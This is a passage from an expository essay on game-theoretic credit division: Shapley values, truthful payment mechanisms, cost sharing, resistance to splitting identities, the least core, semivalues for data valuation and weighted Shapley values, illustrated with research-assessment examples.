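- Two contributors with equal Shapley values must have close estimates.
- If one contributor adds at least as much as another to every coalition, and more to some, their estimates may come out in the wrong order only by a small margin.

An estimate that meets all three conditions at once with probability at least $1 - \delta$ has what they call probably approximate Shapley fairness. The allowed error has a relative part $\varepsilon_1$ and an absolute part $\varepsilon_2$. Their guarantee depends on the least reliable estimate. Each contributor has a fidelity score,

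$$f_i = \frac{(|\phi_i| + \varepsilon_2/\varepsilon_1)^2}{\text{variance of } i\text{'s estimate}},$$

and if $f$ is the lowest of these scores, the failure probability is at most $n/(\varepsilon_1^2 f)$. The best use of the next sample is therefore to improve the estimate with the lowest score.

This guarantee can require far more samples than Hoeffding's inequality. For the three co-authors, with a relative error of 5 per cent, no absolute part and a failure probability of 1 per cent, it requires 240,000 shared orders, while Hoeffding's inequality requires 11,515 for the same accuracy.

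Greco and Scarcello make the stronger claim that a payment rule based on randomly drawn coalitions treats equals equally in every draw. Their formula ensures this only on average. If the only coalition drawn contains just the first of the three co-authors, the formula gives that person 1/3 and the other two nothing.

A university can restore exact equality where it is easy to detect. Two researchers with the same cap are equal if they co-wrote all their papers of nonzero value. Giving both the average of their estimates removes the gap and leaves the total unchanged. Researchers who share no papers can also be equal, but finding them may require comparing the worths of a vast number of coalitions.

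Zhou and colleagues leave budget balance out of their definition because they consider it unsuitable for machine learning, where there is often no fixed sum to distribute. A university does have a fixed sum, which is its score. Zhou and colleagues' sampling method gives some people more samples than others, so the estimates would need scaling to add up to that score. Scaling leaves null contributors at 0 but multiplies any gap between the estimates for equal contributors by the same factor as the estimates.

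## Do the properties hold up when contributors act strategically?

So far, we have taken the worths as given. In practice, a university has to ask its researchers what their papers are worth, and researchers whose credit depends on the answer may not answer honestly. A rule is truthful if no one can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. It is efficient if it always picks an allocation with the highest total worth.

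Greco and Scarcello cite classical theorems by Green and Laffont (1977) and Hurwicz (1975), which show that in general no rule can be truthful, efficient and budget-balanced at once.

### Why the three requirements conflict

Suppose two people want the same good, which is worth $a$ to the first and $b$ to the second, and only they know these values. An efficient rule gives the good to the person who values it more, and either person may also pay or receive money. If the payments sum to zero, the two people's combined gain is $\max(a,b)$.

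Moulin and Shenker (1996), in *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs*, use a standard result about rules that are both truthful and efficient. Each person's final gain must equal the total value plus an amount that does not depend on their own report. Here the gains are $\max(a,b) + h_1(b)$ and $\max(a,b) + h_2(a)$. For them to add up to $\max(a,b)$, we need

$$\max(a,b) = -h_1(b) - h_2(a).$$

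The right-hand side is a function of $a$ plus a function of $b$, so its values at $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$ have the same sum as its values at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. For $\max(a,b)$, the first pair adds up to 1 and the second to 2, so the payments cannot cancel in all four cases.

Contributors have an incentive to report honestly only if each one bears the full effect of their report on the total. A group with only that total to divide cannot make every contributor bear the full effect.

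### Undervaluing your own work

In Greco and Scarcello's example, two agents share a total value of 51, and one optimal allocation gives the first agent 26 while another gives it 25. If agents keep the goods assigned to them, the first agent can avoid getting 25 by understating its value for two goods, because the allocation that gives it 26 is then the only one that looks optimal.

The total is still 51, so the lie does not harm the group. But Greco and Scarcello also consider a variant in which one of the second agent's goods is worth 6 instead of 8. The same lie then leads the group to choose that good, and Greco and Scarcello put the total at 49 instead of 51.

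Researchers A and B face the same temptation. Suppose B's weakest paper, P7, is worth 0.1 instead of 0. The university still does best when A leaves the joint paper P4 to B and submits P1, P2 and P3. But if A reports that P3 is worthless, the university will submit P7 instead, and A has to submit P4 so that B has room for P7.

| A's report on P3 | University's total | A's score on assigned papers | A's Shapley value |
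|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (true) | 5.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 0 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 2.55 |

Under credit by assignment, A gains 0.2 by lying, and the university loses 0.7. The agency cannot detect the lie because it never scores P3. Under the Shapley value, A would lose 0.35 by lying.

### Paying people after the goods have been checked

Greco and Scarcello turn this observation into a payment rule:

1. Each person reports their cap and the values of the goods they could use. The group chooses a selection that is optimal according to these reports.
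2. A verifier measures the true values of the selected goods and everyone's true cap. In research assessment, the agency does this when it scores the papers.
3. To find person $i$'s share, the rule calculates the worth of every coalition from the selected goods alone. It uses verified values for $i$ and reported values for everyone else. The share is $i$'s Shapley value in this game.
4. The rule pays $i$ the difference between this share and the verified value of the goods that $i$ holds. A negative difference means that $i$ pays.

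If both researchers are honest, A holds papers worth 2.8 and receives 0.1, while B holds papers worth 2.6 and pays 0.1. If A lies about P3, A holds papers worth 3.0 and pays 0.45.

The rule does not punish anyone for a wrong report. A's payment depends on the verified values of A's papers, so a mistaken estimate affects A only if it changes the selection. Many earlier mechanisms withheld payment from anyone whose report was wrong. Greco and Scarcello consider this unacceptable in practice because honest people misjudge their own work and verifiers also make mistakes. Punishment would not have stopped A, since nobody checks P3.

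Truth-telling is best for $i$ because it maximises every term in the formula for $i$'s share. Each term is what a coalition can reach with $i$ minus what it can reach without $i$. By the theorem about selected goods, the coalition without $i$ can always reach its best total from an optimal selection, so $i$'s report does not affect the subtracted amount. The coalition with $i$ can also reach its best total if $i$ is honest, and no other report lets it reach more. This holds whatever the others report.

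The budget balances only when everyone reports honestly. Suppose two co-authors wrote one paper worth 1, and the second reports that it is worthless. That report raises the first co-author's share to 1 and leaves the second's at 1/2, so together they receive 1.5. They could agree to do this and split the extra 1/2, so the mechanism protects against lies by individuals but not against collusion.

A university could instead use the official scores for everyone in step 3. The shares would then always add up to its total, because they would all come from the same game. Honesty would still be best for each person if the others were honest, but not necessarily if they weren't.

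Greco and Scarcello prove that, under their rule, honest mistakes in reports change anyone's share by at most three times the largest error those mistakes could cause in the worth of any coalition, with any set of goods.

The mechanism avoids the classical theorems because the verifier learns what each selected good is worth to everyone, including those who did not receive it. Greco and Scarcello consider this a crucial difference from an earlier model by Nisan and Ronen (2001), in which verification showed only what the goods were worth to the agents who held them. Greco and Scarcello's assumption suits research papers, which have official scores, but it fails when values depend on personal taste. For example, if two heirs want the same painting, nobody can measure what it is worth to the one who did not get it.

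### Two randomised versions

Exact shares take too long to calculate for a large group, so Greco and Scarcello propose two versions that use randomly drawn coalitions. The first adds up each person's contributions over the drawn coalitions, repeats this several times and takes the median. Honesty maximises every one of these contributions, so it is the best strategy whichever coalitions are drawn, even for someone who knows the draws in advance. This version gives up exact budget balance, but with high probability the sum of the payments differs from zero by at most a small chosen fraction of the total.

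The second version scales the shares so that the payments cancel, but it is no longer truthful in individual draws. Greco and Scarcello claim that honesty is still best on average, but their proof assumes that the scaling factor averages 1. That need not be true even if the estimates are right on average. For example, if the correct total is 5 and the estimates add up to 4 or 6 with equal probability, the scaling factors are 1.25 and 0.83, which average 1.04.

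Neither sacrifice is necessary if everyone's share is calculated from the same randomly drawn joining orders. The shares then add up to the total without scaling when everyone is honest. Honesty also maximises a contributor's marginal contribution in each order, so telling the truth is best whichever orders are drawn.

| Version | Honesty is best | Budget balance | Equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
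| Exact shares | always | holds | holds |
| Drawn coalitions, medians | in every draw | approximate | approximate |
| Drawn coalitions, scaled | on average (proof incomplete) | holds | approximate |
| Shared random orders | in every draw | holds | approximate |

The second column applies to individuals acting alone, and the last two columns assume that everyone is honest.

### Sharing a cost when nobody can check the reports

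No one can verify how much a person wants something. Moulin and Shenker study users who share the cost of a service, such as access to a network. Each user reports how much the service is worth to them, and a rule decides who gets it and what they pay. Moulin and Shenker require that the rule never pay users, never charge honest users more than the service is worth to them, and serve anyone who reports a high enough value.

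Their Shapley mechanism first offers the service to everyone at their Shapley share of the cost. Anyone unwilling to pay drops out, the mechanism recalculates the shares for the rest, and this continues until everyone left is willing to pay. If the service costs 1 however many people use it, the users split the cost equally.

Suppose the service is worth 0.99, 0.49 and 0.32 to three users:

| Users still in | Price for each | Who drops out |
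|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | the user who values it at 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.50 | the user who values it at 0.49 |
| 1 | 1.00 | the user who values it at 0.99 |

Nobody gets the service, although it would be worth 1.80 to the three of them and costs only 1. In general, with $n$ users whose values are just below $1, 1/2, 1/3, \dots, 1/n$, the loss approaches

$$\frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1n.$$

In return, the mechanism covers the cost exactly, and no individual or group can gain by misreporting. The price falls as more people stay in, so a group can lower it only if some members pay more than the service is worth to them. The same is true whenever costs are submodular, because nobody's Shapley share then rises when others join. Moulin and Shenker show that every budget-balanced rule that groups cannot manipulate works in essentially this way, using shares that never rise when users join.

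Among these rules, only the Shapley mechanism has the smallest worst-case loss. The proof does not assume equal treatment. For any such rule and any order in which users might drop out, each user can be given a value just below the share they face when their turn comes. Nobody then gets the service, and the loss is almost the sum of those shares minus the cost of serving everyone.

The average of these sums over all orders is the same for every rule. Each member of a remaining group is equally likely to leave next, and the group's shares add up to its cost, so the average share of the next person to leave is the group's cost divided by its size. Under the Shapley value, the sum is the same in every order, so the worst case equals the average. Under any other rule, the sum is above the average in some order.

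For comparison, suppose a rule charges the whole cost of 1 to the last user on a fixed list. If three users each value the service at 0.99, the last one refuses to pay and drops out, and the other two then do the same in turn. The loss is 1.97, while the Shapley mechanism's loss for three users is at most about 0.83.

The alternative is to give up budget balance. Moulin and Shenker show that only one truthful and efficient mechanism meets their other requirements, apart from differences that do not affect anyone's gain. If the service costs 1, each user who receives it pays 1 minus its total value to the other users, or nothing if that is negative. In the example with values of 0.99, 0.49 and 0.32, the mechanism serves all three users, but the first pays only 0.19 and the others pay nothing, so someone outside the group has to cover the remaining 0.81.

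Groups can also exploit this mechanism. If two users each value the service at 1/3, it is not worth providing. But if both claim to value it at 1, they get it free.

With a fixed cost of 1, the deficit never exceeds 1, but the Shapley mechanism's worst loss exceeds 1 with four users and reaches 1.93 with ten. Moulin and Shenker still prefer budget-balanced mechanisms because groups cannot manipulate them and the designer can choose among many ways to divide the cost.

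### Do equal treatment and budget balance force the loss?

Moulin and Shenker's result covers only rules that groups cannot manipulate. In *Is Shapley cost sharing optimal?*, Dobzinski, Mehta and colleagues (2018) drop that condition for a service with a fixed cost and show that the Shapley mechanism still has the smallest worst-case loss among truthful, budget-balanced, deterministic rules that treat equal users equally.

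One measure of the loss is the social cost, the cost of the service plus its value to everyone left out. If nobody gets the service in the example with values just below 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the social cost is about 1.83. If everyone gets it, the social cost is 1. With $n$ users, the worst-case ratio is $H_n = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$, which is about 2.93 for ten users.

Guarantees are easier to achieve for social cost than for net gain. *Combinatorial Cost Sharing* (2017) notes that no truthful rule that covers its costs can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible net gain. In the three-user example, the Shapley mechanism achieves no net gain.

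Dropping equal treatment or exact budget balance does not remove the problem. According to *On the optimality of Shapley value mechanism for funding public excludable goods* (Mazorra, 2023), the worst-case ratio grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of users under every truthful rule that covers the cost, even a randomized one. Under some of these rules it grows much faster.

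### One person who appears as two

Contributors can also gain by posing as more than one person. If two people share one resource worth 1, each gets 1/2. If one of them poses as two people, the resource appears to have three owners, each with a 1/3 share, so that person gets 2/3.

The Shapley value shares this problem with every rule that satisfies budget balance and equal treatment and uses only the worths. Those two requirements alone give two interchangeable people 1/2 each and three 1/3 each, so no such rule can prevent people from gaining by splitting.

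In markets for training data, a seller can copy a dataset and offer it under two names. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that under the Shapley value, this never lowers the seller's total payoff if the game is submodular, meaning that a player adds at least as much by joining earlier. In any order of joining, the first of the seller's two identities adds what the seller would have added at that point, and the second adds nothing because its data is a copy. Having two identities gives the seller two chances to join early, so the seller's average contribution is at least as high as with one.

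The Banzhaf value removes the gain from splitting into several identities but gives up budget balance. When a player splits into two identities, each adds something only if the other is absent, which is true of half the coalitions. Each therefore gets half of the original share, and the player's total stays the same. With three identities, the total falls to three quarters of the original share. Splitting can still hurt others. In the example with one resource, the person who splits in two still gets 1/2, but the other person's share falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

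Scaling the Banzhaf shares to restore balance gives 1/3 to each identity and makes splitting profitable again.

A university can use information that the worths leave out: it knows its staff, so one researcher can hardly register twice. But adding a friend's name to a paper has much the same effect on a group's credit. If two groups each have one author on a paper, each gets 1/2, and if one group then adds a second name, its share rises to 2/3.

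If departments are the players, they can gain in a similar way by reorganising. A department with several authors on a paper can split into two and collect two shares instead of one.

Contributors can also gain by merging. Suppose U and V wrote one paper worth 1, V and W wrote another, and each person may submit one paper. Each person's Shapley value is 2/3, so U and W get 4/3 between them. If U and W form one department that may submit two papers, it can reach 2 alone and adds 1 when joining after V. Its Shapley value is therefore 1.5, and V's falls to 0.5. Knudsen and Østerdal (2005), in *Merging and Splitting in Cooperative Games*, study when rules can prevent both merging and splitting, and find that this is possible in some cases and impossible in others. Departments have no incentive to do either if credit is first divided among individual authors.

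### Splitting to share a cost

When people share a cost, a user who adds a second identity is charged a second share. This can still benefit the user if the lower price per share brings in others. In an example based on Mazorra's, a service costs 1, one user values it at 1.1, and two others value it at 0.3 each. Split three ways, the price is 1/3, so the other two drop out, and the first user pays 1 and gains 0.1. If the first user adds a second identity, the price falls to 1/4 and the other two stay, so the first user pays 1/2 and gains 0.6.

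If the first user poses as two people who each offer 0.3, there are four bids and the price per bid is 0.25. Everyone gets the service. The first user pays 0.5 for the two identities and gains 0.6, and each of the others gains 0.05.

Mazorra studies a rule under which posing as two people never saves money. A lone user pays 1, and when there are two or more users, each pays 1/2. The rule is not exactly budget balanced, since ten users would pay 5 for a service that costs 1. It also excludes more people than the Shapley mechanism does. If one of $n$ users values the service at just below 1 and the others value it at just below 1/2, nobody gets it, and the social cost approaches $(n+1)/2$. For ten users, the ratio to the best possible social cost is 5.5, compared with 2.93 for the Shapley mechanism.

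Mazorra proves that no other rule of this kind can do better if it is truthful, covers the cost, treats users anonymously, uses no randomness and prevents users from splitting into several identities. This is because a lone user would pose as two if each identity could join for less than half of what the user pays alone.

Preventing splitting may not be worth this drawback. Mazorra also shows that splitting never raises the social cost under the Shapley mechanism when the cost is submodular and depends only on the number of users. This result assumes that users never choose a strategy when another is always at least as good and sometimes better.

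### Choosing what to work on

A division rule also affects which projects people choose to join. Suppose each project's worth depends on who joins it, and the rule divides that worth among its members. An outcome is stable, or a pure Nash equilibrium, if nobody can gain by switching projects while everyone else stays where they are.

Some rules that satisfy both budget balance and equal treatment lead to no stable outcome in some cases. Suppose there are two identical projects and two researchers, K and L. A project is worth 1 if K joins and 0 otherwise, so L adds nothing. Under equal division, L wants to join K's project to get half of its worth, and K wants to move to the empty project to keep all of it, so one of them always wants to move. The Shapley value gives 1 to K and 0 to L wherever they go, so every outcome is stable.

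The Shapley value always leads to a stable outcome because it has a potential. The potential is a number $P(S)$ for each coalition $S$ such that $i$'s Shapley value in $S$ is $P(S) - P(S \setminus \{i\})$. When a person switches projects, their gain equals the change in the sum of the projects' potentials. Every profitable move raises this sum, and there are finitely many outcomes, so the moves eventually stop.

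In *Potential Games Are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria in Cost Sharing Games*, Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014) prove that a budget-balanced rule guarantees a stable outcome in every game of this kind only if it is a generalised weighted Shapley value. These rules generalise the Shapley value, which weights everyone equally, by allowing people to have different weights or some to rank ahead of others.

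A stable outcome can still be wasteful. Suppose one project is worth 1 and another is worth 0.4, however many people join. Two researchers who both join the first get 0.5 each, and neither will move to the second for 0.4. Together they produce 1 when they could produce 1.4. The last-in rule, which gives each person credit equal to what their project would lose without them, avoids this. If both joined the first project, each would get no credit, so one would move to the second. But this rule is not budget-balanced, as the case of the three co-authors showed.

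In *Optimal Cost-Sharing in Weighted Congestion Games*, Gkatzelis, Kollias and Roughgarden compare the worst-case inefficiency of cost-sharing rules. In their model, users differ in how much they add to the load on shared resources, and costs are polynomials in that load. Among rules that guarantee a stable outcome, the Shapley value has the lowest worst-case inefficiency. Without that requirement, charging people in proportion to their load lowers it further.

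## When is it reasonable to give up one of the properties?

A university with fixed individual caps can use the Shapley value to divide its score among contributors and keep every property discussed so far. Keeping them all is harder, or less useful, when money cannot move between contributors, when groups are free to leave, when the scores serve only to rank people, or when some contributors have a stronger claim than others.

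### When money cannot change hands

In Bei and colleagues' research-budget example, the Shapley values of the five proposals add up to 1.31 million units of value, the most that the agency's $200,000 can produce. But the agency can distribute only funding, and each proposal turns funding into value at its own rate. Proposal A produces 10 units per dollar, so it needs $85,700 to reach its Shapley value of about 857,000 units.

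| Proposal | Funding needed to reach its Shapley value (thousands) | Funding in the closest allocation (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85.7 | 61.9 |
| B | 53.8 | 38.9 |
| C | 52.2 | 37.8 |
| D | 45 | 32.5 |
| E | 40 | 28.9 |
| Sum | 276.7 | 200 |

Giving every proposal its Shapley value would take 276,700 dollars, which is more than is available. Bei and colleagues instead look for the allocation that guarantees every proposal the largest possible fraction of its Shapley value, which here is 72.2 per cent. The total falls from 1,310 thousand to about 947 thousand, while an equal split of 40,000 dollars each would produce only 764 thousand.

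How large a fraction can everyone be sure of? If there are $n$ contributors and extra resources never become more productive as a contributor receives more of them, everyone can get at least $1/(\ln n + 1)$ of their Shapley value. The proof uses the random order of joining:

1. After each arrival, divide all the resources in the best way among the people present. A newcomer adds at most the value of what they hold at that moment.
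2. The person in position $j$ is equally likely to be any of the $j$ people present, so on average they hold $1/j$ of each resource. Over all positions, these average holdings add up to $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$ times the supply, which is at most $\ln n + 1$ times.
3. Shrink everyone's average holdings by that factor so that they fit the supply. Because returns never increase, a given fraction of the resources produces at least that fraction of the value.

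In the worst case, nothing much better is possible. Suppose there is one resource, and each person is far more productive than the next. The $i$-th most productive person adds almost their full value if they join before everyone more productive, which happens with probability $1/i$. So they need about $1/i$ of the resource, and these needs again add up to $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$.

Bei and colleagues find better guarantees for more restricted problems:

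| Restriction | Fraction of the Shapley value that everyone can get |
|---|---|
| Returns never increase | $1/(\ln n + 1)$ |
| Also, total demand for any resource is at most $D$ times its supply | $1/(\ln D + 2)$ |
| Constant returns, with $k$ types of contributor | $1/k$ |
| Constant returns, with productivity differing by a factor of at most $\gamma$ | $1/(\ln \gamma + 1)$ |

For 1,000 contributors, the first guarantee is only about 13 per cent. With two types of contributor and constant returns, it is 50 per cent.

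An agency that wants the most impact for its money can object to losing 28 per cent of the possible value. Bei and colleagues reply that maximising the total treats the similar proposals B and C very differently. The assumption about returns may be harder to defend, because it requires Proposal E to produce 29 per cent of its value with 29 per cent of the money it asked for. That is not plausible for a project that needs a whole machine. Bei and colleagues leave indivisible resources to future work.

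### When groups can leave

If the members of a coalition can leave and work on their own, its worth is what they would get by doing so. The core is the set of divisions that give no coalition a reason to leave. The shares $x_i$ must add up to $v(N)$, and every coalition $S$ must receive at least its worth:

$$\sum_{i \in S} x_i \ge v(S).$$

The core contains the Shapley value when the game is supermodular, meaning that people add more to larger coalitions. In allocation games, however, the core is usually empty. If researchers A and B could reach 3 and 2.6 alone but only 5.4 together, no division of 5.4 gives each of them at least what they could reach alone. This could happen under the 2011–2014 VQR rules, since two universities could each submit a joint paper. In a submodular game, the solo worths add up to at least $v(N)$, so the core is empty unless they add up to exactly $v(N)$.

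The least core lets every coalition fall short of its worth by up to $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest value for which such a division exists. For A and B, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the shares are 2.9 and 2.5, the same as their Shapley values. For the three researchers with eight papers, the Shapley values are 14.5, 14.5 and 16, and the largest shortfall is 2.5. The least core reduces the largest shortfall to 2.33, with shares of 14.67, 14.67 and 15.67.

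The two rules can differ much more when some contributors are easy to replace. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (Harris, Prasad and Trockman, 2026) uses the least core to pay creators whose work a language model draws on to write an answer. A coalition is worth 1 if the model can answer the question from its members' web pages alone, and 0 otherwise. The core is then empty unless some page is necessary for every successful answer.

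The least core may contain several divisions of credit. Harris and colleagues recommend choosing the one with the smallest sum of squared shares, which gives equal contributors equal shares.

| | Shapley value of pages 1, 2 and 3 | Least core |
|---|---|---|
| First question | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Second question | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
| The two results added | 1.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
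| Both questions treated as one game | 1.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

On the first question, page 1 gets everything because the question can be answered with page 1 and either of the others. If page 2 or page 3 received anything, page 1 and the other would gain by leaving together. Pages 2 and 3 get nothing, although the answer needs one of them. The table also shows that the least core is not additive. A platform that settled accounts after each question would pay page 1 more than one that settled them monthly.

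Harris and colleagues choose the least core because it minimises the largest incentive any group has to leave. Computing it exactly requires checking every coalition, and 32 pages form over four billion. Their method starts with a few coalitions, computes a division, searches for a coalition that receives too little credit, adds it to the list and repeats. In tests with 32 pages per question, it matched an earlier sampling method with a median of about 2,200 calls to the model instead of 8,192.

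On one of the two datasets, however, both methods left a shortfall of about 0.64, even after excluding the 1 per cent of tested coalitions with the largest shortfalls. Some groups of pages that could answer the question alone therefore received only 0.36. When three pages could each answer a question alone, the smallest possible shortfall is 0.67. Where sources overlap this much, the least core does not make the division stable in any ordinary sense.

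In a faster version, the model guesses which coalitions receive too little credit. This version needed only 64 to 145 calls, but some variants gave no credit to as many as 47 per cent of the pages that contained a full answer.

The least core also limits how much any one contributor can receive. Everyone else together must get at least their worth minus $\varepsilon$, so

$$x_i \le v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) + \varepsilon.$$

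The least core has an advantage over the Shapley value when a contributor helps small groups but harms the full one. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, trained an image classifier after adding a red marker to every dog picture and some cat pictures. The marker can then lower the classifier's "cat" score for a complete cat picture. The Shapley value also counts the marker's effect on fragments of the picture, and in their tests it often gave features like this more credit than the least core did. In allocation games, no contributor lowers the total, so this argument does not apply.

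Stability can also concern how a group forms. *Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths* (Lim, 2026) treats the random order of joining as a real procedure that pays each person their marginal contribution on arrival. Each person may join when asked or let someone else go first. In a submodular game, waiting never helps because a person's contribution cannot rise as others join. These payments are therefore acceptable at every step in allocation games.

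In supermodular games, people can gain by joining later. Suppose two people achieve 1 together and nothing apart. The first to join gets 0 and the second gets 1, so whoever is asked first would rather wait. Lim proves that the Shapley value of a supermodular game is in the core, but that someone gains by waiting unless the game is additive, meaning that each person's contribution is the same whichever coalition they join.

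A different payment schedule can fix this. In the example, the second person could get 1/2 on arrival and the first the other 1/2. Lim shows that every budget-balanced division has a payment schedule that gives no one a reason to wait, provided that payments may be negative.

Restricting the schedule can change the final shares. Suppose persons 1 and 2 must both join to produce a value of 1, and a third person adds nothing. Lim considers schedules that divide whatever the newcomer does not get equally among those already present. Of these, the schedule closest to marginal-contribution payments gives 11/24 to each of the first two and 1/12 to the third. The first two get 11/12 between them, so they would do better to leave and produce 1 on their own.

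### When only the ranking matters, or the worths are noisy

Budget balance matters less when nobody is dividing up a total. In data valuation, for instance, people score training examples by how much they improve a machine-learning model's accuracy, often to remove the worst ones.

Many of these scores are semivalues, which average a contributor's marginal contributions with weights that depend only on the size of the coalition. If $a_i(k)$ is $i$'s average contribution to coalitions of $k$ others, a semivalue is

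$$\psi_i = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} w_k\, a_i(k), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} w_k = 1.$$

The Shapley value gives each coalition size the same total weight, $1/n$, and is the only semivalue that is budget-balanced in every game. The Banzhaf value gives each coalition the same weight, so medium sizes, which have the most coalitions, count most. For a person with nine colleagues, the Banzhaf value gives 0.2 per cent of the weight to joining first and 49 per cent to joining four or five others, compared with 10 and 20 per cent under the Shapley value.

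*Beta Shapley* (2021) made an early case for dropping budget balance in machine learning. It argued that the requirement for data values to add up to the model's total performance may be neither sensible nor verifiable, and proposed a family of semivalues that suffer less from noise. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) addressed the related problem that training a model twice on the same data can give different accuracies. It proved that, among all semivalues, the Banzhaf value tolerates the largest errors in the worths before two clearly different examples can swap ranks.

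The Banzhaf value gives no single coalition much weight. In a group of ten, an error of 0.1 in the worth of one person alone changes that person's Shapley value by 0.01 but their Banzhaf value by only 0.0002.

In *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026), Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues added randomly labelled points to a small dataset. The total Shapley value of the original points fell by over 25 per cent, but their Banzhaf values did not change, and the new points had Banzhaf values of zero. Zhang and colleagues say that scaling can restore the total if someone needs it.

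Even so, dropping budget balance can change the ranking. Suppose three people wrote one paper worth 1 and two others each wrote a solo paper worth 0.3, with no cap.

| | Each co-author | Each solo author | Two highest-scoring people | Their joint worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.33 | 0.3 | two co-authors | 1 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.25 | 0.3 | the solo authors | 0.6 |

The two rules rank co-authors and solo authors in opposite orders, and scaling cannot reverse a ranking. Neither rule finds the best pair, a co-author and a solo author, who are together worth 1.3. Both do worse than choosing a pair at random, which gives 1.14 on average.

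Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, explain similar failures in machine learning. A single score for each example cannot show which examples duplicate one another, so the highest-scoring ones may all teach the model the same thing. Changing the semivalue's weights does not fix this. Tian and colleagues instead calculate separate Shapley values for each test case, then combine them so that further help with a case the model already gets right counts for less. In their experiments, this made selection by Shapley values and other semivalues much more effective.

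Another difficulty is that the worths depend on the analyst's choices. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) considers a linear regression with 1,000 records and 100 variables. With fewer than 100 records, the standard method has no unique solution. An analyst could reasonably use another method for such small sets or assign them zero worth, but the choice changes the scores. The Shapley value puts a tenth of its weight on contributions to these sets, while the Banzhaf value puts almost none there.

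Another such choice is how to measure a model's performance, for example how heavily to count false positives against false negatives. Diehl and Wilson show that a biased analyst can search among defensible worths for those that favour particular contributors. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) independently finds that rankings depend on the choice of worths and offers a way to measure how much. By 2026, the more pressing question is whether the worths can support a ranking at all.

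Budget balance matters more when the scores determine payments. In federated learning, several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) argues that balance is much more relevant there because the scores go to participants, not to individual data points. But balance alone does not make the scores good prices. In the market studied by *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (2025), a seller can gain by misreporting costs whether the buyer pays Shapley values or last-in contributions.

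A university could use a score that isn't budget-balanced to decide which researchers to invite to a workshop, but it would have trouble defending the use of that score to divide a grant, because the shares might not add up to the amount of the grant.

### When contributors have unequal claims

Equal treatment can be the wrong requirement when contributors differ in ways that the coalitions' worths don't reflect, such as seniority, money invested or a prior agreement. Weighted Shapley values give up equal treatment but keep budget balance, additivity and the null-player axiom. According to *Weighted Average-convexity and Cooperative Games* (2022), Shapley first proposed them with positive weights, and Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet extended them in 1987 to allow weights of zero.

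The ordinary Shapley value divides each coalition's Harsanyi dividend equally among its members. A weighted value divides it in proportion to their weights $\lambda_i$:

$$\phi_i^{\lambda} = \sum_{T \ni i} \Delta(T)\, \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_{j \in T} \lambda_j}$$

Kalai and Samet's version also sorts contributors into ranked classes, and only those in the highest class present in $T$ share the dividend of $T$.

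Suppose three people have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and a project worth 1 needs all of them. Only the full group has a dividend, so the shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The result is very different for one paper that any of the three could submit. Each person then has a dividend of 1, each pair has −1 and the trio has 1. The first person's share is

$$1 - \tfrac35 - \tfrac34 + \tfrac12 = \tfrac{3}{20}.$$

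| | Weight 3 | Weight 2 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project needs all three people | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Any of them could submit the paper | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.58 |

The person with the largest weight now gets the least because weights divide losses as well as gains, and that person bears most of the pairs' negative dividends. A larger weight makes a person likely to come later in the joining order, which raises their share when the last arrival completes the project and lowers it when the first arrival contributes the whole paper.

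Greco and Scarcello's two measures of worth give the same ordinary Shapley values but different weighted ones, so the choice between them matters once contributors have weights. If A has three times B's weight, A gets 2.85 under the first measure and 2.95 under the stricter one, compared with 2.9 without weights. A university that wants a larger weight to mean a larger share must therefore use the stricter measure. Harmonic counting is one example of weighting. When a paper needs all three of its authors, harmonic counting gives them their weighted Shapley values with weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

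Weighted values still satisfy marginality in allocation games. Clark and Montgomery-Smith (2018), in *Shapley-like values without symmetry*, study additive, budget-balanced rules that never give a person less than their smallest marginal contribution or more than their largest. They prove that every such rule is a weighted average of rules that pay each person their marginal contribution in a fixed joining order. Each of these fixed-order rules satisfies marginality in an allocation game, so any weighted average of them does too. Once the weights are fixed, the shares depend only on the worths, so selection independence also holds.

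The main objection is that someone has to choose the weights. If the lead author did more of the work, changing the worths is usually better, because the worths at least describe something people can argue about. Weights make more sense when the claim has nothing to do with what anyone produced.

*Recovering Weighted Shapley Values from Position Preferences* (Ertemel, 2026) gives a way to check whether a set of weights reflects coherent judgements. An evaluator considers projects that need two people and says how much each position is worth. If the first position is worth 1.5 times the second, and the second is worth twice the third, then the first must be worth three times the third. When some positions are worth nothing beside others, the resulting priorities must also be consistent. Ertemel proves that pairwise judgements fit a weighted Shapley value exactly when they pass these tests,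 and that one comparison for each pair is then enough to recover the weights. A committee could test its own judgements this way before using them, but consistent judgements may still be unfair.

Priority can also be based on who actually came first. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) considers markets where some sellers offer original data and others offer data derived from them. If the derived data add nothing new, the ordinary Shapley value gives the original data only half of the total. The proposed rule credits the original data first and gives later groups only what they add. Equal treatment still applies within each group. The rule needs a reliable record of which data came first, since a seller who passes off a copy as the original would receive the whole value.
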